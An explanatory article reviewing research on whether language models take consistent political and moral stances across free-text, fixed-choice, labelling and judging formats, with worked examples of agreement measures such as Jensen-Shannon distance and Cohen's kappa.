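# Do language models take the same political and moral stance when they write as when they classify?

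## One normative question, four ways to ask it

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. This lets it write an essay, answer a quiz or sort documents into categories. Many requests to these models touch on normative questions, which are about what is right, good or ought to be done, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. The output usually takes a position, which researchers call its stance. The stance can be supportive, opposed, neutral or unclear.

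Researchers' claims that a model "leans left" or "values fairness" usually rest on one kind of output. *MillStone* (2025) lists several studies that used multiple-choice quizzes to place models on a political map, and Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, observes that most work on political bias in models relies on closed survey questions written for humans. Ordinary users ask chatbots for essays, information or opinions, and rarely give them surveys. Chalkidis counts any question of the form "Is it ethical to..." as a request for the model's opinion. Businesses and researchers also use the same models to classify. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) mentions news, policy and content moderation among the areas where models are now used, and reports that a model's measured political position shifts with the answer format. If a model takes different stances when it writes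 and when it classifies, its quiz score is poor evidence about the editorials it will draft or the posts it will flag.

### The four forms

The euthanasia question comes from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), which introduced a set of about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. A researcher can ask a model the euthanasia question in at least four ways.

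| Form | Request | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text answer | Write a short opinion on whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. | A paragraph in the model's own words |
| Fixed-choice answer | Is euthanasia morally acceptable? (A) yes (B) no | One option from the list |
| Text labelling | Here is a paragraph by a hospice nurse. Does it support or oppose euthanasia? | A category for the paragraph |
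| Text judging | Here are two essays, one for euthanasia and one against. Which is better? | A preferred essay, a tie, or a score for each |

Everything below the top row is classification, and it is easy to let that one word cover all of it. But a fixed-choice answer gives the model's own view, a label describes what somebody else wrote, and a judgment ranks how well they wrote it. ("Own view" is shorthand for the stance that a model's outputs take when someone asks for one. Moore and colleagues set aside whether models truly have beliefs, and the comparison does not depend on the answer.)

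Prompts vary widely within each form. For free text, Moore and colleagues requested arguments rather than an opinion, using the prompt "In one paragraph, give me arguments about the following question". The stance is whichever side the paragraph favours. One scenario in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) casts the model as a scientist whose creation the military will probably use for mass destruction. The prompt requires a clear decision on whether to continue, in at most 50 words, and forbids neutrality, so a model that hedges under the first prompt has to choose a side under this one. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models reply to real posts by politicians, or quote the posts with a comment, as a user of X would.

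Fixed-choice questions also vary. Osman and colleagues offered four options (support, oppose, neutral, not sure) and asked about each post five times, in terms of alignment, favorability, compatibility, agreement and support. With yes-or-no questions, researchers must also decide which stance "yes" represents. In Moore and colleagues' data, for example, answering "yes" to a question about supporting factory farming counts as opposing animal rights.

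### What the model produces

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A free-text answer repeats this step for a paragraph or more. The software can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that two runs give different paragraphs, or it can always take the most likely token, a setting known as temperature zero. A classification needs far fewer steps. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) capped its classification and selection tasks at 3 tokens and its generation tasks at 500.

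*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to read a model's answer to a fixed-choice question. A researcher can let the model write and then find the chosen option in the text, by matching patterns or by having another model read it. Or the researcher can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token, before the model writes anything, and record the more likely one.

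"The model chose yes" can refer to the probabilities of the answer options or to the answer the model writes, and the two can differ. Suppose the model puts 30% on "A" (yes), 10% on "B" (no) and 50% on "I" as its first word. Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" gives "yes". But if the model writes its answer, it will most likely start with "I", and the sentence may then become a refusal or even a choice of "no". *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that such mismatches are common in some models, because a model built for conversation may open with "Sure" or decline a sensitive question.

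Probabilities do have one clear advantage over a tally of answers. As Moore and colleagues point out, they distinguish a model that is evenly split on every occasion from one that is firmly for euthanasia in one wording and firmly against it in the next. Both models could give each answer half the time, so a tally would not separate them.

Researchers began reading answers from probabilities when they worked with base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model asked whether euthanasia is acceptable may well continue with another survey question, since survey questions tend to follow one another in documents. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, or by first showing the model a solved example. Moore and colleagues gave their base models the question "Is this a question?" with "yes" as the selected answer.

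An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow requests, typically on sample responses and human ratings. Public chatbots are instruction-tuned. They can answer a multiple-choice question directly, but their answers can also include preambles, caveats and refusals, which is why Wang, Hu and colleagues argue for reading the text of the answers. Researchers like to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version because the extra training could change the model's stance, or only how readily it states one.

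Free text raises a different problem because each paragraph has to be read to decide what stance it takes. With thousands of paragraphs, researchers usually use a language model for this, called the judge model. Moore and colleagues gave each paragraph to Llama 3, which was also one of the models under test, and asked which of the listed answers it leaned toward. Osman and colleagues used a separate model, Gemma-3-27B, to sort replies and comments into support, oppose, neutral and uncertain.

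The name "judge model" is unfortunate, because the model labels text rather than judging it. Using one also adds a labelling task to a typical comparison between free text and fixed choice, and a labelling error looks exactly like an inconsistency in the model being tested. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites this extra stage as one reason why its free-text scores vary more from run to run than its multiple-choice scores. When people checked the judge used by Osman and colleagues, it was right on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quote-comments. That is accurate enough to identify broad patterns, but not to establish from one paragraph that a model is inconsistent.

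### What would count as consistent

A model might answer "yes, euthanasia is morally acceptable", write a paragraph in favour of it, label the hospice nurse's paragraph "opposes", and choose the essay against euthanasia as the better of the two. There may be nothing wrong with any of these outputs if the nurse does oppose euthanasia and the essay against it is better, even though a naive count would put two outputs for euthanasia and two against.

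#### Free text and fixed choice

Only the model's two answers to the question itself have to match. Moore and colleagues use this same example to state the rule that a model that answers "yes" should also write free-text arguments that support euthanasia. They call the similarity between the two answers use-case consistency.

The rule applies only when the question is the same on both sides, and small changes of wording can change the question. A person may oppose euthanasia morally without opposing it legally, so a "no" on moral acceptability does not contradict an essay in favour of legalisation. Neutral answers also complicate the comparison. If the model picks "yes" and then writes a paragraph that weighs both sides, the mismatch is milder than if the paragraph had argued against. If the list offered no neutral option, the model may have picked "yes" mainly for that reason. Osman and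 colleagues read a sample of disagreements by hand and concluded that a disagreement need not mean an unstable stance, since some came from hedged wording, refusals or replies to a side issue.

#### Labelling someone else's text

Here the label should depend on the paragraph, not on the annotator's opinion of euthanasia. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines a text as expressing support when a human reader who knows the context would infer that it does. *ConStance* (2017) instead defines the target as the stance of the person who wrote the text, so an annotator who correctly sees no stance in an ambiguous tweet can still be wrong about its author.

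Human labellers' own politics can slightly affect their labels. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to label a typical opinion as "agree", and Democrats leaned the other way. The study treats this small effect as a bias to allow for. The same bias could affect more of the results when a model does the labelling. A study of Reddit posts about the Israel–Gaza war, also called *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), used a language model's labels to train a second classifier, and warns that any political slant in the labels could spread through the whole analysis.

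A single wrong label proves little, because the model may have misread the paragraph. Errors are more informative when they consistently lean toward the labeller's own stance or away from it. A strong link between a model's opinions and its labels is therefore a problem, although one would hope for a strong link between its opinions and its essays. Pooling the two links into a single "consistency score" mixes an undesirable result with a desirable one.

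A model can also be asked to label its own text. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs of requests in which a model answers a generator query ("what is 7+8?") and then checks that answer in a validator query ("7+8=15, True or False?"). It is obvious what checking a sum means, but checking a paragraph on euthanasia could mean asking whether it supports euthanasia, which is labelling, or whether it is right, which is a fixed-choice question about the model's own view. The paper includes a political labelling task in which the model writes as an advocate of gun control and must later say whether that advocate or a defender of the Second Amendment more likely wrote the text. The label should match the text's stance, but only because any careful reader could identify that stance from the text.

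#### Judging which text is better

Quality judgments fall somewhere between these two standards. Debate judges routinely vote for the side they disagree with, and researchers who collect human ratings of arguments ask annotators for the same detachment. The question in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) begins "Disregarding your own opinion on the topic" and asks whether the annotator would recommend the argument to a friend preparing a speech. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) keeps that instruction and has annotators separately mark the argument as pro or con. *Multilingual Argument Mining* (2020) asks whether the argument is a good one for someone who already holds the stance in question.

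Judges probably can't be expected to set their own views aside completely. If the essay in favour rests on the premise that a competent adult's wish to die settles the matter, a judge who thinks this premise false will find the essay weaker, and that is a judgment about the argument as much as a prejudice about the topic. The scoring criteria can also bring in the judge's view. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) had models assess opposed answers to contested questions for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and anyone rating the "accuracy" of a moral position would probably have to consult their own. Some connection between view and verdict is therefore tolerable here, but it becomes a problem when the same side keeps winning however well the other side writes.

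Testing for that requires essays of equal quality on both sides. Radharapu and colleagues had another copy of the same model write both texts, in up to 100 words each, and used a further copy to check that neither conceded the point. They also swapped the order of the two sides in half the cases. They found that models that often stayed neutral when answering a question would still pick a side when comparing the two texts. Despite its name, their "answer generator" picks from agree, disagree and debatable, so it is closer to a fixed-choice answer than to free text. This finding is suggestive, but a model might write better essays for one side of a question, and then a fair judge would favour that side too.

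Human ratings of the same texts would help separate the two explanations. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) run a similar check. Their judge compares 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders, and they compare its preferences with quality scores from human annotators. The arguments in each pair share a topic, but the check measures only how well the judge assesses quality, so a judge could do well on it and still lean toward one side whenever two arguments are nearly equal in quality.

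## How agreement between the two outputs is measured

Li and colleagues compute a score called generator-validator consistency by having a model check its own answers. The score suits arithmetic and trivia better than opinions, but the measures that political studies use share its main weakness.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

Suppose the generator query asks for a more humorous version of "The economy is bad." The model's rewrite is the generator response. The validator query then shows the model its own rewrite and asks whether it is funnier than the original. The model's "yes" or "no" is the validator response. Under the simplest scoring rule, the pair of responses is consistent if the validator response is "yes", and the model's score is its percentage of consistent pairs.

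A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 100% under this rule. Li and colleagues therefore added randomness in two ways. On some tasks, they randomly requested either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the model then had to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. On the others, the validator query offered two options, A and B, in random order, and only one fitted what the model had written. With these changes, a model that always answers "yes", or always "A", scores about 50%.

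They ran the test in June 2023 on four models that are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest only.

| Task: what the model writes, then checks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: right and wrong answers to sums; is this one correct? | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic: change one number so that an equation hits or misses a target; does it hit? | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
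| Harmful questions: a harmless or harmful reply; is it harmful? | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Prompt prioritisation: a text in an assigned persona; which persona wrote it? | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering: a correct and a misleading answer; which is correct? | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer: a rewrite in a given style; which text has more of the style? | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
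| Average (%) | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

The GPT models have no score on harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply whichever version they received. Their averages therefore cover five tasks, while Alpaca's covers six. Over the same five tasks, Alpaca would still only average 61.5%.

A low score doesn't show whether the model went wrong when writing or when classifying. In Li and colleagues' example of prompt prioritisation, the task with the gun-control advocate, the advocate has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The model writes that the right to bear arms is critical, then picks the Second Amendment's defender as the likelier author. This counts as inconsistent, but the label is sensible, and the mistake was dropping the persona while writing. GPT-4's 52% could mean that it labelled texts at random, or that it dropped the persona in half of its texts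 and labelled all of them correctly.

Researchers can ask a model for a wrong answer to a sum, but they can't do the same for a question about euthanasia. The nearest equivalent is to pick a side at random, ask the model for an essay supporting it, and have the model label the essay's stance, but this tests only labelling.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) also object, in *RankAlign*, that the score covers only the answers a model is most likely to write. They want the generator and validator to agree about every candidate answer, so they compute log-odds from each and correlate the two across all candidates. The generator's log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model starts its answer with the candidate word. The validator's are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The small model Gemma-2-2B had a correlation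 of 0.76 on questions about categories and 0.58 on questions about synonyms. Its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

A perfect correlation may be the wrong target, however. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that the generator's probability depends on both how correct an answer is and how common it is. Helium and oganesson can both be correct answers to a chemistry question, but a model will write "helium" far more often. The method also requires short answers that researchers can list in advance, so it can't be used on opinion essays.

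### Distance between two sets of probabilities

A model might give "support" a probability of 90% in one format and 60% in another. Its top answer is the same both times, but something has moved. Moore and colleagues use a measure that registers such shifts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same labels, let M be their average. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / M(c)),

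and the sum runs over the labels c. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they separate.

Moore and colleagues often compare more than two distributions, such as one for each of five wordings of a question. They therefore find the centroid, which is the distribution with the smallest total divergence from all the others (Nielsen, 2019, provides an algorithm). The inconsistency score is the average divergence between each distribution and the centroid.

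Take the worst case with two labels, a complete flip from certain support, P = (1, 0), to certain opposition, Q = (0, 1). By symmetry the centroid C is (½, ½). The average of C and P is M = (¾, ¼), so:

- KL(P‖M) = ln(1 / 0.75) = 0.288
- KL(C‖M) = ½ ln(0.5 / 0.75) + ½ ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.144
- JS(C, P) = (0.288 + 0.144) / 2 = 0.216

Q is equally far from the centroid, so the average is also 0.216. But Moore and colleagues give the maximum for two labels as about 0.46, which is the square root of 0.216. For three distributions, each certain of a different label, the formula gives 0.318, while the stated maximum for three labels is about 0.56, again the square root.

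The scores in the paper are therefore almost certainly square roots of the divergence, known as Jensen-Shannon distances, although no formula in the main text or appendix includes a root. According to the appendix, the measure for two distributions is exactly half the ordinary divergence, but that would give 0.35 for a complete flip, which matches neither version. The discrepancy may come from SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, whose "jensenshannon" function returns the square root. Using it would produce the stated maxima.

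This affects how bad a middling score looks. If a model moves from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against, the printed formula gives 0.051, less than a quarter of its maximum, while the square root is 0.225, about half of its maximum. Anyone who reads the published scores as divergences rather than their square roots will misjudge how far the answers moved.

It also affects the comparison with people. Human participants could only answer "yes" or "no", so a person whose leaning shifted from 80–20 to 20–80 would probably be scored as a complete reversal, at .46, while a model with the same shift would score .225. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes them overestimate human inconsistency.

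For free text, the tested model answered each prompt once, at temperature zero, so each wording of a question produced a single paragraph. The free-text distribution came from the judge model's reading of that paragraph. A spread-out distribution therefore reflects the judge's uncertainty about what the paragraph meant rather than the tested model's uncertainty about euthanasia.

### Agreement by chance

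It is simpler to assign one stance to each output and count how often the two match. This is raw agreement, and it can be very flattering. Here are invented results for a model that answered 100 questions in both formats:

| | Free text: support | Free text: oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice: support | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Fixed choice: oppose | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two formats agree on 84 questions. But the model supports 90% of the proposals in each format, so even if the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Both would be "support" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both "oppose" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

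Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that the agreement could have exceeded chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If the model had instead supported half of the proposals in each format and still taken the same stance in both on 84 of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

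Real question sets can be as lopsided as the invented one. In Moore and colleagues' dataset, "yes" means support for 94% of the uncontroversial questions about the United States and 65% of the controversial ones. A model that habitually answers "yes" would appear to consistently support nearly everything in the first group. *Framing the Narrative* cites this habit, known as acquiescence bias, as a reason to collect open text alongside answers on a five-point agree/disagree scale.

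Balanced questions help keep a model's tendency to agree from skewing its score. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write an opposing version of each of its 89 political statements. A model that agrees with everything then scores in the middle of the left-right scale, much as a model that always answers "yes" scores 50% in the test by Li and colleagues. *The Future of Facts* (2026) accounts for this tendency in its scoring instead. If users propose a false fact one time in ten, a model that accepts every proposal is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts as useful.

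Kappa can also be misleading on political questions, where a model may take the same side almost every time. Suppose a model supports women's rights on all 100 questions in fixed choice and on 99 of them in free text. Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 99%, so kappa is zero, even though the model is almost perfectly consistent. Kappa measures how well a model's answer to each question in one format predicts its answer in the other, and there is nothing to predict when the answers don't vary. If a study prints the full table of counts, readers can tell whether a low kappa comes from inconsistent answers or uniform ones.

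### Reading a stance from a paragraph

All of these measures need a stance for every free-text answer, and the tools for extracting one vary a lot in quality. Faulborn and colleagues had 88,110 answers from eleven models to classify. They first checked an off-the-shelf classifier, which earlier researchers had used for the same job, against their own hand-labelled answers and found it inadequate. So they trained their own on 1,320 answers, which one of them had labelled as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated.

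For the test, two of them independently labelled another 264 answers. Their kappa was 0.68, so even careful human readers differed fairly often, and they settled the differences by discussion. The new classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.93, about double the off-the-shelf classifier's score. For each label, F1 combines the share of answers given the label that should have it with the share of answers that should have the label and receive it. Macro F1 is the average across labels, with every label counted equally.

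The 0.93 score, though, applies only when the classifier is at least 90% confident. Faulborn and colleagues discarded everything below that threshold, about a third of the data. Their breakdown by label adds up to 182 test answers rather than 264, which is consistent with a score computed only on the confident cases. The discarded answers are unlikely to be a random third, because hedged and rambling paragraphs are harder to classify. Those paragraphs are also the most likely to disagree with a fixed-choice answer, so dropping them could make a model look more consistent than it is.

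Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose language model to judge responses to *IssueBench*, a large collection of realistic writing requests on political issues. They labelled 500 responses by hand, on a scale from "only pro" to "only con" with a separate class for refusals, and disagreed on 14. They then tested 13 language models as judges, with eight prompts each. The best, Llama-3.1 70B, scored a macro F1 of 0.77, or 0.88 after they merged "only" with "mostly". It almost never mistook a text in favour for a text against. This is reassuring for a study of consistency, where the worst error is one that makes matching outputs look contradictory.

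Moore and colleagues checked their judge against two other language models instead of human labels, and found a median kappa of about 0.7 (using a version of kappa for more than two raters). This is weaker evidence because, as they note, language models may all miss the same features of a text.

### How judge errors change the score

Suppose that there are only two stances and that the judge reads a paragraph correctly with probability q, whichever stance it takes. Let a be the true share of questions on which free text and fixed choice match. The judge records a match in two situations: the stances match and it reads the paragraph correctly, or they differ and it misreads the paragraph. So

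observed agreement = a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q).

For a perfectly consistent model, a = 1 and the observed agreement equals q. If the judge is right 88% of the time, this model appears 88% consistent, and the judge's errors account for all of the apparent inconsistency. With the same judge, a model with a true agreement of 80% appears to have 73%. At a true agreement of 50% the judge's errors cancel out, and below 50% they make the model look more consistent than it is.

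If q is known, the formula can run backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians worked out in the 1970s for imperfect tests:

true agreement = (observed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here q₁ is the chance that the judge records a real match as a match, and q₀ is the chance that it records a real mismatch as a mismatch. If both are 0.88, an observed agreement of 80% becomes 89% after correction.

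The correction is only as good as the estimate of the judge's accuracy. For the judge used by Osman and colleagues, 31 correct readings out of 35 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 95%. At the top of that range, an observed agreement of 80% corrects to about 83%. At the bottom it corrects to more than 100%, which is impossible. With 35 checked replies, then, a reader can't tell a model that contradicts itself on one question in six from a model that never does. With 500 hand-labelled texts, the margin on a judge's accuracy would shrink to about three points either way. (An F1 of 0.88 is not an accuracy of 88%, so the *IssueBench* figure can't go straight into the formula.)

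Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because the judge may be more accurate on one model's outputs than on another's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example from software testing. A new system truly passes 65% of its tests and the old one passes 63%. The judge recognises 90% of the old system's passes but only 87% of the new one's, and correctly rejects 95% of failures for both. Its scores therefore show a loss of 0.25 percentage points, when the new system is really 2 points better.

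A similar problem could easily arise when researchers compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Base models produce rambling text, and if the judge mislabels such text more often, the base model will look less consistent even if its stances are just as steady. Hand-labelled samples from each model would reveal this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's accuracy and how much it differs between the models being compared. A study that reuses one set of hand labels for every model should justify doing so.

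### Neutral answers and refusals

Of the 500 responses that Röttger and colleagues labelled by hand, 93 were neutral or ambivalent and 60 were refusals, so almost a third took no side. Suppose a researcher compares a set like this with the same model's yes-or-no answers, and the two match whenever the written response takes a side. The measured agreement still depends on how the researcher treats the responses that take no side. It is 100% if the researcher drops them, 69% if they count as mismatches, and 85% if they count as half a match.

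Labelling evasive answers "unrelated" instead of neutral can double a measure of political leaning. Faulborn and colleagues compute the leaning towards one side as the share of that side's statements that the model agrees with, minus the share that it disagrees with. The total includes neutral answers but excludes "unrelated" ones. If a model agrees with 40 left-wing statements, disagrees with 10 and answers 50 evasively, its score is 0.3 when the classifier labels the evasions neutral and 0.6 when it labels them unrelated.

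Researchers could instead offer a neutral option in the fixed-choice question too, but it is unclear what choosing it would mean. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites survey research in which people picked the middle option both when they moderately agreed and when they were undecided. The study therefore lets models refuse but gives them no middle option, on the grounds that one makes answers less valid on polarising topics. However, a model can then refuse the questions on which its answers in the two formats would have differed.

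Adding answer options also changes the scale. When Moore and colleagues let models abstain, the number of labels rose from two to three, and the maximum inconsistency rose from about .46 to .56. Most models became slightly more consistent when inconsistency was measured as a percentage of the maximum, but the unadjusted scores did not change significantly.

Even with a fixed list of options, the wording of the instruction affects a model's answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that has no neutral option. Models gave substantively different answers when the prompt did not force them to choose, and when it did, their answers varied with how it forced the choice.

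## The same question answered by choice and in free text

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found an early sign that the two formats can disagree. They gave models the Political Compass Test, and the models changed their answers when they were not forced to choose. Some models also declined to pick an option or gave no coherent answer. The researchers therefore argued against treating a forced choice as a model's opinion. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) used the same test in *LLM Tropes* and also got different results from closed and open answers.

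The models in both studies are now several generations old, and results from one quiz written for people are limited evidence. It remained unclear whether larger models would still answer plainer questions differently by choice and in free text.

### Eight thousand questions

Moore and colleagues asked models questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They mostly used large models, with at least 34 billion parameters, because many smaller ones couldn't handle multiple choice. They included Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, Command R from Cohere, the Chinese model Yi, a Japanese model from Stability AI, and GPT-4o. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which were short and mostly yes-or-no, and two of the researchers checked them by hand. They concluded that large models are "relatively consistent" when someone rewords a question, asks a related one, translates it, or switches between multiple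 choice and free text.

Moore and colleagues measured topic consistency, which is how similar a model's answers are across related questions on one topic. They scored the multiple-choice answers and the free-text paragraphs separately and then compared the two scores, so their figures don't measure whether a model gave the same answer in both formats. Yi was 27% more consistent in multiple choice than in free text, and Stability AI's model was 57% more consistent. Llama 2 was 20% less consistent in multiple choice.

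A model could get a perfect consistency score in each format and still contradict itself between formats. For example, it could support euthanasia every time when it answers five related multiple-choice questions, but oppose it every time when it writes a paragraph on each one.

Use-case consistency would be the direct comparison, but neither the written results nor the appendix gives a number for it. The 27% and 57% therefore don't show how often a model's paragraph matched its choice.

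Language may also contribute to those two gaps. Yi answered questions about China in Chinese, and Stability AI's model answered questions about Japan in Japanese, while Llama 3 judged the paragraphs. If Llama 3 labels Japanese arguments less reliably than English ones, the paragraphs will look less consistent than they are. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference when they used GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead. That counts against this explanation, although all three judges could share the same weakness.

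The finding that models are at least as consistent as people applies only to related and reworded questions. Of the 165 participants, 84 answered several related questions on one topic and 81 answered rewordings of the same question. None wrote paragraphs, partly because it is hard to find participants who are willing to, so there is no human baseline for switching from a choice to a paragraph. On related questions, the participants' average inconsistency was .29 on the scale, which has a maximum of about .46, compared with .19 for Llama 3 and .12 for its base model.

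The averages also hide large differences between topics. Llama 3 scored about .4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. The questions probably explain some of this difference. The euthanasia questions ask whether euthanasia should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were. Someone can sensibly answer "yes" to both, but the first "yes" counts as support and the second almost certainly counts as opposition. Sensible answers to the women's rights questions, on matters such as equal pay and workplace discrimination, would all count toward the same side.

 

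Someone can reasonably answer "yes" to both questions, but the first "yes" counts as support and the second almost certainly counts as opposition. On the women's rights questions, such as those on equal pay and workplace discrimination, a "yes" always indicates the same stance.

Base models were usually more consistent than their instruction-tuned versions. But the score measures how far a model's probabilities move between questions, so a base model that puts 55% on "support" every time gets a nearly perfect score without having much of a stance.

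### Replies to politicians' posts

Osman and colleagues compared the formats directly and found much less agreement. They built their collection, WorldPOLL, from 108,125 posts on X by 216 politicians. They machine-translated the non-English posts into English, removed reposts, greetings and posts with links or mentions, and used a small language model to pick out the controversial ones. They then kept 4,600 varied posts, 100 from the government side and 100 from the opposition in each of 23 countries.

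Each model saw each post in seven prompts. Five were fixed-choice questions. The other two had the model act as a social media bot and write one or two sentences, either as a reply to the politician or as a comment above the quoted post. In all seven, the model was told to identify the post's stance before giving its own.

Osman and colleagues compared the formats using one model, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B, and 2,000 posts from ten countries. They kept the 1,460 posts on which at least four of the model's five fixed-choice answers agreed. The fixed choice matched the stance of the model's reply on 873 of these posts (59.8%) and the stance of its quote-comment on 809 (55.4%). All three outputs agreed on 714 posts (48.9%).

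The paper also reports agreement of 75.8% (1,107 cases) between "the MCQ and quote prompts", where MCQ means the fixed-choice questions. This conflicts with the 55.4% that it has just given for the same pair. The only pair without a figure is the reply and the quote-comment, so the 75.8% probably belongs there. If so, the 1,460 posts divide up like this:

| Outcome | Posts |
|---|---|
| All three outputs agree | 714 |
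| Reply and quote-comment agree, fixed choice differs | 393 |
| Fixed choice and reply agree, quote-comment differs | 159 |
| Fixed choice and quote-comment agree, reply differs | 95 |
| All three differ | 99 |

When exactly one output differed from the other two, it was the fixed choice in 393 of 647 cases, or 61%. If the format made no difference, it would be the fixed choice about a third of the time. Gemma's two pieces of free text mostly agreed, which suggests that the gap between choosing and writing is more than random variation. Some of that agreement could come from the judge model, though, which read both texts and may have misread them in the same way.

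Judge errors can't easily explain the whole gap either. The judge was right on 31 of 35 replies, so at that rate it would misclassify about 167 of the 1,460. If every error had turned a real match into a mismatch, errors would account for 167 of the 587 mismatches between fixed choice and reply, and true agreement would be 71%. The judge was right on 28 of 35 quote-comments, so errors could account for at most 292 of the 651 mismatches there, which would put true agreement at 75%. The correction for a judge that chooses between two stances gives lower figures of 63% for replies and 59% for quote-comments.

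These estimates are uncertain because they depend on a check of only 35 texts. The judge was right on 28 of them, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64%. At that rate, its errors could account for about four-fifths of the quote-comment mismatches. The texts also came from seven models, so the check gives little information about the judge's accuracy on Gemma's texts in particular.

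### What the disagreements look like

Two annotators read 30 of the disagreements, chosen to cover the six most common patterns. Each case had three outputs, so there were 90 to assess.

| Finding | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong label from the judge | 3 |
| Weak, hesitant or qualified agreement or disagreement | 22 |
| Reply or comment or choice that missed the post's main point | 10 |
| Claim that there was too little information | 9 |
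| Refusal to take a stance | 5 |

Sixty of the 90 outputs were free text, and the judge got three of them wrong. At the error rates from the earlier 35-text check, it would have got about nine wrong, and probably more in a sample made up entirely of disagreements. The judge may therefore be more accurate than that check suggests, which would make the gap between formats more likely to be real, but thirty hand-picked cases aren't enough to establish this.

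Weak stances were much more common. One Spanish post condemned American bombing in Venezuela and called on Spain to break its alliances with the United States, starting with NATO. The model expressed sympathy for the concern, then warned that leaving alliances could harm Spain's security. A judge could label this reply as opposition or as balanced, and either label may not match the fixed choice.

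Other posts barely contain a position. In one, Labour promised "A Britain that is better off". When given fixed choices, the model picked neutral because the post had no policy details. In free text, it called the promise bold and said that voters would want specifics. The annotators used this reply as an example of a text that the judge had mislabelled. It is hard to say what would count as consistent answers to this post.

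All five refusals came from the fixed-choice prompts, which is unsurprising given the instructions. Both free-text prompts told the model to express a clear opinion and not to refuse merely because the post was political. The fixed-choice prompts offered "neutral" and "not sure" as answers, and only one of the five fixed-choice prompts had a similar instruction against refusing. A model can therefore avoid taking a political side without breaking its instructions only when the prompt is fixed-choice.

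That difference could account for much of the 40% mismatch between fixed choices and replies. Instruction-tuned Gemma gave neutral answers to 22.1% of fixed-choice questions. If all of those answers had passed the first filter and all the corresponding replies had taken sides, they would account for more than half of the mismatches. The real share is probably lower, because neutral answers were often unstable. The most useful figure would be the number of mismatches between support and opposition, but Osman and colleagues don't report it.

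### Instruction tuning and model size

To avoid judge errors, Osman and colleagues used only the fixed-choice prompts to study the effects of training and size. These results therefore show how consistent a model's choices are across five wordings, but not whether its writing matches those choices.

Instruction tuning made all three tested models more neutral. The table shows agreement across the five prompts, first with all answers and then without "neutral" and "not sure".

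| Model | Neutral answers: base → tuned | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, sides only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

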